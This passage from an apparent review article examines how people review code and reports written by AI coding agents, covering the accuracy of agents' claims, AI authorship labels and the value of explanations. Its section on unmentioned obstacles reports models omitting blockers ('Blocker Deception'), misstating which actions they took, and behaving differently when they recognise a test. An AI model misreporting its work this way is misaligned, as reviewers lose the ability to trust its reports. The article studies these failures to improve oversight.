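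The merge times are even weaker evidence. Flagged requests took longer to merge on average, but those from Copilot, Devin and Claude Code merged faster than unflagged ones. Only the difference for Codex was statistically significant. The overall average of 55.8 hours is higher than any single agent's average because the breakdown by agent omits three of the 115 merged requests. The other 112 averaged about 34 hours, so those three must have averaged about five weeks.

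Flagged requests still had lower acceptance and longer merge times after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This adjustment can't separate the effect of misleading descriptions from that of unfinished work or code that reviewers would have rejected anyway. The best remaining evidence, the 25-point gap for Codex, is consistent with reviewers distrusting descriptions that don't match the change, but experiments are needed to test whether people notice false explanations.

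### Checking an agent's statements one by one

Leith checked whether what an agent said was true. He studied a tool that Claude models wrote in full, which recovers undocumented data formats from Apple software. He had all the code and its history, along with the agent's replies to 678 instructions. SWE-chat rarely offers such a complete record, since its median repository has eight recorded sessions.

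A model split the replies into 9,967 parts. Leith kept the 6,818 that a reader was most likely to notice, such as concluding paragraphs, bold text and summary tables, and had about 3,900 of them checked. For a statement of fact, the checkers searched, read or ran the code as it stood when the agent made the statement. For a diagnosis, they checked whether a repair based on it later fixed the problem.

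| Type of statement | Example | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | 1,174 tests passed and none failed | 94.3% |
| Explanation of how existing code works | A certain line runs when a field has a certain type | 91.1% |
| Diagnosis of a problem | A search runs past the end of a function and picks up its neighbours | 89.3% |
| Proposed fix | Split the code at its branch points instead | 79.4% |

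Two models from competing companies judged the statements independently, and their figures differ by less than two percentage points in every row. Leith checked 400 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement.

The low accuracy figure for proposed fixes is misleading because it counts as inaccurate 107 proposals that the user turned down. People also decline workable ideas because of their cost, risk or small benefit. Without the 107 proposals, accuracy rises to 93.4%, about the same as for reported facts.

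The remaining errors are plausible and confidently stated. In one reply, the agent wrote that four functions were called "millions of times", 33 seconds after it had measured the highest count at 296,681. In another case, the user couldn't find a file, and the agent said it was in the agent's own separate working environment. The agent then ran the same command there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because earlier attempts to create it had silently failed.

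The agent also proposed raising a limit in the program to recover missing values. The user asked for a test first, and raising the limit as much as thirtyfold recovered none of them. The test took one request and prevented a useless change to the program.

Small error rates add up over a long reply. If each statement has a 94% chance of being right and errors are independent, a reply with four statements has about a 22% chance of containing at least one error. Leith found a similar rate, with 23.0% of replies containing an inaccurate fact, explanation or diagnosis.

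These figures aren't directly comparable with those from SWE-chat, where a human found no support for 63 of 99 hand-coded claims, because the two studies measured different things. If an agent said the tests pass without having run them, and happened to be right, Leith's checkers would count the claim as accurate because they could run the tests themselves. The SWE-chat check would count it as unsupported. The SWE-chat sample was also weighted towards claims that were difficult to match.

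Leith studied one program, one user and one family of models, so the percentages may not apply to teams that build websites or write security policies. The percentages also count every statement equally, although a wrong diagnosis, which can lead to a repair that leaves the original fault in place, matters more than a wrong count of function calls.

### Obstacles that an agent doesn't mention

A report can be accurate in every statement and still mislead if it leaves out an obstacle. Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a new timeout on a file of recorded customer sessions. The file is missing, so the agent uses a few sessions it made up and reports that the timeout works as requested. The developer will assume the agent used the recorded sessions.

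OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend. In two tests, however, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

According to the documentation OpenAI published with the models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they were more likely to omit "known obstacles". These omissions are more serious than the unmentioned file reads in SWE-chat, because the missing information would change what the reader concludes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

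OpenAI had already held back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it reported its own work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or hadn't taken.

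OpenAI also reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Teams that use other agents could try telling them to list every failed command, missing file and skipped step in their closing message. This takes almost no effort, but the agent still writes the list itself, so an empty list doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

Tests may also overstate how accurately agents describe their everyday work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may report its obstacles more carefully during the test than when it works in a developer's repository.

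### What a reviewer should check first

A reviewer with only a few minutes should start with any statement that a check passed. Reviewers use such statements to decide how closely to read the rest, and agents sometimes make them without having run anything. About a third of the claims in the SWE-chat reports concerned such outcomes. The reviewer can confirm in the automated check results that the tests ran on the final commit, and rerun them if they didn't. Some tools link each claim to the log entry behind it, which makes the evidence faster to find.

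The reviewer should next check that every change the agent listed appears in the diff, and that every file changed in the diff appears in the agent's list. Unlisted changes are more dangerous than claimed work that wasn't done, because the unmentioned code will go into the product. Checking a claim that the agent pushed a commit or opened a pull request can usually wait, since anyone who looks for the commit or pull request will notice if it's missing.

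An agent's diagnosis is worth checking when the change depends on it. If an agent reports that uploads fail because of a slow database and adds a cache to fix it, the reviewer can ask for a test that fails without the cache and passes with it, rather than accept the explanation because it sounds right. Explanations of parts of the system that the change doesn't touch matter less, though Leith found them wrong about as often.

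None of these checks would expose the timeout change, because the tests did pass on the final commit, the description mentions both edits, and the agent offered no diagnosis. To find what the report leaves out, the reviewer has to search the session log for failed commands, deletions and edits to tests. The search would return two of the log's five entries, the failed upload test and the edit directly after it that made the test pass.

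## Does disclosing AI authorship change how reviewers judge code?

A disclosure label is the shortest record that can accompany a change. From a label on the timeout change, the reviewer would learn that an agent wrote both altered lines, but nothing about the failed test. Jarmak points out that a label neither verifies the code nor shows that it is defective, so it can help only if it changes what the reviewer does. Most practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they trust AI pull requests less than human ones. Experiments in which reviewers see the same code under different labels have had more mixed results.

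### What a label could change

A label disclosing AI authorship could lower the reviewer's opinion of the author or the code, make them look at the code for longer, or help them find errors. These effects don't have to occur together. The reviewer of the timeout change might think less of Lena Vogt for using an agent, read both lines twice, and still approve the shortened test.

Counting only the errors caught is also misleading, because reviewers may reject sound code too. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 changes, four of them faulty. Without labels, she rejects two faulty changes and two sound ones, so she is right about 16. With labels, she becomes more suspicious and rejects three faulty changes and six sound ones. She catches one more error but is right about only 13 changes.

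### Opinions of the author and the code

In an early experiment by Huang and colleagues (2020), 37 students reviewed pull requests that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine. They accepted the machine's pull requests less often, though Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. The machine was an automated repair tool from before large language models, and it supposedly worked without human help.

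In an experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu (2025), described in Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), disclosing AI use lowered reviewers' ratings of the author's competence but hardly changed their ratings of the code. The 1,026 participants reviewed identical Python code, and the researchers varied the supposed author's gender and whether they had used AI. Competence ratings averaged 6.18 on an 11-point scale for authors said to have used AI, compared with 6.80 for the others.

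Reviewers who had not adopted the assistant rated AI users' competence 0.90 points lower, while those who had adopted it showed no significant difference in their ratings. Lower ratings aren't necessarily unfair, because code partly written by an assistant is weaker evidence of the author's skill. But that doesn't explain why the penalty depended on whether the reviewer had adopted the assistant.

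The penalty was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. In an interview in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai says that men faced no penalty, which conflicts with the 0.41 figure. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that women face a larger penalty is therefore weaker than the evidence for a penalty overall, although male non-adopters marked women down by 1.79 points.

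Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, found no penalty for disclosing AI use at Microsoft. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For two of them, the commit message ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation", and for the other two it stated that the author had used no AI. The researchers also varied the author's job title between Level 1, the lowest rank, and Principal, a senior one, and randomly assigned the code to authors for each participant.

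| Effect on the rating of the author's competence | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI use disclosed | −0.034 | −0.130 to 0.061 |
| Principal instead of Level 1 | +0.178 | Excludes zero (p < 0.001) |

The scale combines four standardised ratings. The penalty that Gai and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on this scale, far outside the interval for AI use. The AI label also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, the number of comments or whether the reviewer would recommend the author for a job.

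Nobody checked whether each participant had noticed the label, which weakens the result. Some clearly had, because 28 of 238 written remarks on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But if only half the participants noticed the label, the interval would allow a penalty of up to about 0.26 among those who did, close to the penalty Gai and colleagues found. The study therefore rules out a penalty of that size only if most participants read to the end of the commit message.

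### The author's job title

The author's job title affected how reviewers rated both the author and the code. They judged identical code to be lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a Level 1 engineer. Senior and junior reviewers did this to a similar degree.

This doesn't prove that reviewers care more about rank than about AI use. The title appeared beside the author's name and photo in a header that stayed on screen, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in the commit message. The two titles were also several ranks apart. A more prominent AI label, or a comparison between adjacent ranks, might have narrowed the difference between the two effects.

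Butler and colleagues also estimate how much this bias matters in practice. In more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds than junior ones of meeting strong pushback. That difference is equivalent to about 0.53 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.178 would account for about a third of it. They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and even that is doubtful, because the title changed ratings in their experiment but not the number of comments, which was their closest measure of pushback.

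An earlier study by Yabesi and colleagues found that an author's seniority changed how long reviewers spent on a pull request but not how they rated the code. Their participants were university students, who may care less about job titles than people working in a company hierarchy do.

### How long reviewers look

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but above some passages the researchers added a highlighted comment attributing the code to an invented AI tool and giving the date and the prompt. Each passage had this comment for some participants but not others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

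Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 (33%) for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. It made little difference to the shortest and simplest passages.

The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the eye's jumps. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change jump length, so the researchers conclude that reviewers spent more time without reviewing more thoroughly. Jump length alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a reviewer who reads a difficult condition three times makes jumps of the same length as one who reads it once, but has probably examined it more thoroughly. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people who look longer at faulty code also find more faults.

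The cause of the longer looks is also unclear. Only labelled passages came with a prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of believing that AI wrote the code from the effect of having a description of what the code was meant to do. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven read it as documentation, and two did both. Reviewers might have looked just as long at human-written code with a one-line description above it.

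Twenty participants said that the label did not change what they looked for. The other 12 adjusted their criteria to the mistakes they expected from AI. Those who distrusted it checked the logic more closely, while those with more trust in it looked for problems of style and consistency. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people. A label could draw such a reviewer's attention away from the kind of error in the timeout change. A game developer said they gave strangely complex code the benefit of the doubt if a person had taken the trouble to write it, but not if it came from AI.

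A label can also change which parts of a patch reviewers look at. In a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues, summarised by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. That shift would help reviewers of the timeout change, where the only visible sign of trouble is in the test file.

### Whether reviewers catch more errors

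Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files but did not measure whether anyone found them. Butler and colleagues also used code with known bugs, but counted comments without reporting whether the comments identified the bugs. Two other experiments come closer to measuring whether a label helps people catch errors.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that participants fixed more bugs when told that AI had written the code. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, and told half of them its source. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the others, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on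 one. They also reported more effort and spent about 23% more time looking at the screen. Of the 14 people who were not told the source, 11 never suspected that AI had written the code.

Jarmak treats this as strong evidence for disclosure, but notes that the experiment used short pieces of code in a laboratory. The result also warrants caution because each group had 14 people, the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it was one of many comparisons. The participants knew they were repairing code and could run and edit it, whereas a reviewer often reads a diff without knowing whether anything is wrong. Copilot's errors were also sometimes absurd by current standards, such as giving a lion feathers. Knowing that AI wrote the code may prepare people for such mistakes but help less with plausible errors from newer models.

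The larger experiment found no benefit from disclosing AI authorship. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labeled as human or AI. They measured acceptance of incorrect revisions separately from rejection of correct ones, so that suspicious reviewers who rejected more of everything would not be mistaken for better reviewers.

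The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and there was no supported evidence that the label changed this effect. This is discouraging because the label added the most time to complex code in the eye-tracking study. If that extra time caught many errors, the label should have reduced how often participants accepted incorrect revisions to complex code.

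Disclosure might still have protected reviewers a little. If about 190 people saw each label and roughly half of them accepted a given revision, the experiment would miss a true difference of ten percentage points about half the time. Singh and colleagues' results therefore make a large effect unlikely, but a label could still help a team by an amount too small for this experiment to detect.

### Why the results differ

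One explanation is that the penalty fades as AI use becomes normal. At the company that Gai and colleagues studied, fewer than half the engineers had tried the assistant, and those who had adopted it did not penalise authors for using AI. Butler and colleagues found no detectable penalty in a sample where 97.8% used AI to generate code. Both findings fit this explanation, but neither proves that using AI makes people more tolerant. Engineers who already thought well of AI may have been the first to adopt it. The companies also differed in country, culture and how they presented the AI label.

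Schilke and Reimann (2025) expect the penalty for using AI to last. In 13 experiments on tasks from analytics to creative writing, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even if only for proofreading. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear. Because the experiments measured trust in a person, they provide little evidence about whether disclosure affects how well reviewers find bugs.

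Another explanation, that reviewers accept AI as a tool but not as an author, fits only two of the experiments. Huang and colleagues found a penalty when they presented the machine as the sole author, and Butler and colleagues found none when they presented AI as an assistant. But Gai and colleagues also described AI as an assistant and did find a penalty, and Singh and colleagues attributed whole revisions to AI and found no supported effect. Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust an autonomous AI more than a person who admits to using one, because shared work makes it unclear who is responsible.

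The distinction could still matter for coding agents, which now often write the whole change. Many add a trailer that names the AI as a co-author. Butler and colleagues wrote their disclosure before this became common, and caution that reviewers may react differently to such a trailer.

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by what each study measured.

| Study | Role of the AI | Opinion of the author | Judgment of the code | Attention | Errors |
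|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Sole author | Not compared here | Slightly fewer acceptances | Measured by eye tracking | Not compared here |
| Tang and colleagues | Author of faulty code | Not measured | Not measured | More time looking | More bugs fixed |
| Gai and colleagues | Assistant | Lower | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Butler and colleagues | Assistant | No detectable change | No detectable change | No change in comments | Not measured |
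| Khojah and colleagues | Author of marked passages | Not measured | Not measured | Longer looks, same eye jumps | Not measured |
| Singh and colleagues | Source of a revision | Not measured | No supported effect on acceptance | Not measured | No supported effect |

The direct conflicts are between Gai and Butler on opinions of the author, and between Tang and Singh on errors. Reviewers can think less of an author without changing their rating of the code, as participants did in Gai and colleagues' study. They can also look at code longer without making better decisions. The conflict about errors matters more for review. Singh and colleagues had a far larger sample and a task closer to ordinary review, so their result deserves more weight, although it concerns single revisions and not whole pull requests. All the experiments used program code, so they don't show how a label would affect someone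 reviewing a security policy.

### Should authors have to disclose AI use?

About half of open-source AI policies require disclosure, according to both *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) and *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*. The main argument for requiring it is that reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-generated code, as Tang and colleagues' uninformed group showed. A reviewer who doesn't know that an agent wrote a change has no reason to ask for the agent's session log. Disclosure also helps investigators find an agent's other changes after a fault is discovered, even if the label didn't affect anyone's judgment during review.

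Gai argues against forcing people to disclose AI use because she expects some to avoid AI for fear of being judged and others to lie about how much they use it. In her team's survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no loss of standing with their manager had adopted the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. This doesn't prove that fear kept people away, since engineers who never use a tool may also assume that their managers disapprove of it. The risk is real for some people, but most respondents expected little harm, with averages of 1.75 for men and 1.96 for women on a seven-point scale.

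Authors who disclose AI use also face a disadvantage that others can avoid by staying silent. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined contributions that open-source maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of these cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These are some of the worst contributions, so the disclosure rate among all AI users may be quite different. But if people who submit careless work rarely disclose AI use, reviewers who check unlabeled code less carefully will give some of the worst submissions less scrutiny.

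A label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers who gave extra attention to every labelled change would be giving it to nearly every change.

Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, whom HR Reporter also interviewed, favours disclosure for now but thinks it may become unnecessary once AI is everywhere. For code, it is better to keep the record and change how reviewers see it. Jarmak advises teams to decide which review decision a label should influence, and to attach the label to the smallest piece of code where the information survives the merge. Khojah and colleagues recommend making the prompt available on demand instead of storing it as a comment in the code. Both proposals attach the information to the code rather than to the author's profile, where it would be more likely to affect opinions of the person. A team worried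 about unfair judgments should also consider hiding job titles during review, since Butler and colleagues found a clear bias related to them.

Jarmak also suggests comparing equivalent changes with and without disclosure in a team's own tools. The team could plant known faults in some changes, leave others sound, and count the faults reviewers catch and the sound changes they reject. But it would need nearly 400 reviews of faulty changes with disclosure, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of faults caught.

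## Do explanations and comments help reviewers catch errors?

Unlike a disclosure label, which identifies who wrote a change, an explanation gives the reviewer a reason to believe the change is right. It helps when checking it takes less time than working out independently whether the change is correct, and does harm when the reviewer accepts it instead of checking. Suppose a reviewer would need ten minutes to evaluate a change on her own. If the explanation lets her settle the question in two minutes, she will probably check. If checking the explanation would also take ten minutes, she may find it convincing and approve the change without checking anything.

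### The cost of checking

People who make decisions with advice from an AI often accept its wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance. In most early experiments, explanations did not reduce it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose how much effort to spend, and that the explanations in those experiments had saved them very little effort. In their own five experiments, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance because following a highlighted path took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

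Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, applied a similar idea to published experiments, sorting 29 tasks by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Many of the unhelpful explanations highlighted the words or factors that had influenced the AI, which tells people something about how the AI reached its answer but not whether the answer is right.

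The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. One of the five successes also looks weaker now. In that experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, people answered difficult questions after talking to a chatbot. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on factual questions, people who continued beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they could and trusted the chatbot on the rest.

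Explanations of code vary widely in how much checking they save. Checking the claim "This function is safe when two requests arrive at once" takes about as much work as finding out independently. A reviewer can check "Without this line, an empty file crashes the program" in a minute by deleting the line and running the program on an empty file.

An explanation may persuade people even if it is hard to check. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted its ratings in the same direction, even though people need little help with such questions. Reviewers may be easier to sway about unfamiliar code, because they have less knowledge to judge the argument with.

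The effort of checking code also depends on how well the reader knows it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 participants programmed with and without a chatbot and then searched the code for planted errors. They found 11% more errors in code they had written than in code they had generated, and finished 20% faster. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. A developer who submits an agent's work may therefore also be a poor judge of the agent's explanation.

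### Do comments help programmers judge assertions?

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, ran the most direct test of explanations attached to generated code. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. The assertions in this study stated what must be true of a function's result. Some researchers have proposed that people review these short assertions instead of reading all the generated code, which works only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

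The 86 participants were Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each received ten functions, each with one model-written assertion. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct result.

One of the functions takes two lists, `a` and `b`, and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. This assertion about its result is wrong (with the names changed for readability):

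`assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])`

The assertion counts how often each value occurs in the result instead of in list `a`, so it doesn't exclude repeats, although the counting makes it look as if it does. If `a` contains 1, 1 and 2, and `b` contains 1 and 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion expects two and raises an error. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it. This was the largest gap for any of the 26 functions, though on average only about 14 people judged each assertion.

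Some assertions came with a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The researchers used a model to write comments of different quality and checked them by hand. The table paraphrases the comments for the correct assertion, which requires the result to be sorted, have no repeats, and contain only elements found in both lists.

| Type of comment | What the reader learns from it | How it differs from the assertion |
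|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every element is in both lists; the result is sorted and has no repeats | It doesn't |
| Over-specified | The same, and each element occurs only once in each list | Adds a condition |
| Under-specified | Every element is in both lists; the result is sorted | Leaves out the ban on repeats |
| Incorrect | The result contains all the elements that the lists share | Adds one condition and leaves out others |
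| None | Nothing | No comment |

Participants accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart, since they rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Someone who guessed would reject both kinds equally often.

That ability wouldn't improve a set of assertions much. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 20 are wrong. Reviewers with these accuracy rates would accept about 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall from 20% to about 15%, and the team would lose about 21 correct ones.

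Participants were about as confident in their wrong judgements as in their right ones, averaging about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion itself was correct. The time they took was a better indicator of mistakes. They took an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions that they recognised as wrong, and 97 seconds on those they mistakenly accepted. This difference would be expected if some participants approved an assertion because it looked right, without checking further.

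The comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that they would help. Participants spent about 94 seconds on an assertion without a comment and between 105 and 115 seconds on one with a comment, with exact comments taking the longest.

The odds of a right judgment were lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). Odds are the number of right judgments for each wrong one, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 42%. If people with exact comments were right 67% of the time, for example, their odds would be 67/33, or about 2.03. Multiplying by 0.58 gives 1.18, which corresponds to being right 54% of the time, a drop of about 13 percentage points.

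Under-specified comments also raised people's average confidence, from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25 (p = 0.005). Accuracy was lower with these comments than with none (54.3% against 62.7%), but the researchers call that difference anecdotal. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the rise in confidence, and is only moderately convincing because the study made several comparisons without correcting for their number. Neither effect has been shown for over-specified or plainly incorrect comments.

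Incomplete comments could mislead reviewers by leaving out the part that needs checking. For example, a comment on the faulty assertion above might describe the result as a sorted list of the shared elements and omit the counting condition, which contains the error. The comment would match the description of the function, so a reader who compared the two would find nothing wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits how participants in a follow-up study worked.

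In that study, ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They usually read the description or comment first, then used the code to confirm their understanding. Comparing the assertion with the function condition by condition worked well when a whole requirement was missing. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

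A useful comment on an assertion might therefore give an example that could break it. A reader given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 could find the faulty assertion's error in seconds. The exact comments in the experiment only restated the assertion in English, so the reader still had to think of an example.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now very old, and each concerned a single short function. Newer models would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't make people better at recognising the ones that remain. Participants with more experience of programming, Python or assertions were no more accurate than the others.

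### Trust and agreement

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, varied how much an AI reviewer explained. Their 34 participants decided whether to accept nine small changes from an open-source Python project, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it. For three changes, participants saw only this recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of review comments, about 320 words on average. For the remaining three, the tool added highlights in the code that opened more detailed explanations, with about 470 words per change.

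| What participants saw | Trust in the tool, out of 5 | Agreed with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

Participants trusted the tool more with detailed explanations than with a bare recommendation, and agreed with it more often when it added only the comments. The other pairwise differences in trust and agreement, and the differences in time, could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that details give reviewers more grounds to object, which would explain why the most trusted version did not produce the most agreement. Consistent with this, every written remark that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning was a response to the most detailed version. One participant noticed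 that the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation.

However, the AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision, so a participant who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice bad advice, and the scrutiny that seemed healthy led people away from the project's decision. A fault in the software that assigned changes to conditions also made some combinations more common than others, so part of the difference between conditions may come from the changes themselves. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with some deliberately flawed recommendations, which would test whether explanations help reviewers catch them.

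Comments can also make people use more of the AI's code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers try to solve a JavaScript problem on their own and then gave them a solution from GPT-4, with or without comments. Participants' final code, ignoring any copied comments, was closer to the AI's solution when that solution had comments (p = 0.027). There was no sign that this effect was weaker among more experienced programmers.

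All the AI's solutions in Li and colleagues' study were correct, so people were right to use them. The comments may have helped people understand why a solution worked, or simply made it look more professional. If comments improve understanding, they should help people reject faulty code, but if they only make code look better, people will use more faulty code too. Li and colleagues recommend that toolmakers add comments to encourage adoption, but more adoption is desirable only when the code is correct.

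### Readers who can't check the code

Some people who approve AI-generated work can't read the code and see only an explanation of it. A billing manager who confirms what an invoice service should be able to access is in roughly this position. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience. A model wrote and ran code to analyse a company's sales, and participants read a description of its methods and results. The researchers edited the descriptions where necessary to match the code and avoid unexplained jargon.

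Participants saw a warning with each task that the AI often made mistakes, had to restate its method in their own words, and could win a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay for finding the most flaws. They still missed many serious flaws. In one task, the AI had to examine the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most didn't object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, an omission that takes knowledge of marketing, not programming, to notice.

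Participants noticed errors in what the AI had done more often than things it had left out. An accurate explanation can make an omission especially hard to notice, because everything the explanation says is true. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether they helped or harmed. It does show that an accurate explanation, a warning and a financial incentive are not enough to make people reliable checkers.

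A second survey, with 18 people, tested two changes to the explanation. When it was divided into clear steps, eight of nine participants noticed the untested prices. When it also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. On four other tasks, participants found the most flaws when they saw the alternatives, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. With nine people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may prompt people to think more critically but become a burden when they are too technical.

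Recchia and colleagues tested a similar idea with 192 participants and questions that a model answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants read arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with the model. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Showing reviewers the case against a change could therefore help most when the change is bad, but it would also have to avoid making them reject too many good changes. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Both experiments used general questions, so the idea still needs to be tested with code.

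### Do well-structured descriptions speed up review?

A clear description could save reviewers time even if it didn't help them find errors. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found that those with more structured descriptions tended to get faster responses from reviewers and be completed sooner. The evidence is observational, and most of it comes from differences between agents. OpenAI Codex, the only agent that used headings and lists frequently, had the highest merge rate (82.6%) and the shortest median time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it.

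That median was 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute. Nobody can review much code in that time, however well the agent organises its description. Many developers had probably inspected the work before the pull request existed, or merged it without a review. Codex also made smaller changes than the other agents, which alone would shorten the process. Cursor had the next shortest time, and its descriptions were mostly plain text.

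The link with reviewers' first responses is weaker still. Differences between agents accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how soon someone first commented, and only 7,408 of the pull requests received a comment. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code may explain the association. Finding out whether structure saves time would require giving reviewers the same change with differently organised descriptions and measuring both how long they took and how many errors they caught.

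### The best case for explanations

The most useful explanation gives a reviewer accurate information that isn't in the code, or points her to the lines she needs to check. For the timeout change, "Updated the upload test" gives her nothing to check. "Shortened the simulated upload from 20 minutes to 10" is accurate but repeats the diff. "Shortened the upload in this test because it failed when the session ended after 15 minutes" is only a few words longer, but it tells her why the line changed. She can then restore the old number and run the test to see whether uploads still work, instead of having to investigate the reason for the change.

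An explanation of intent can help in the same way. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) contrast the summary "Added a 5-second timeout to the external API call" with the purpose of the change, which is to keep an application from hanging when another service stops responding. The summary adds little to what the diff shows. A reviewer who knows the purpose can ask whether five seconds is short enough and what the user sees after the call times out.

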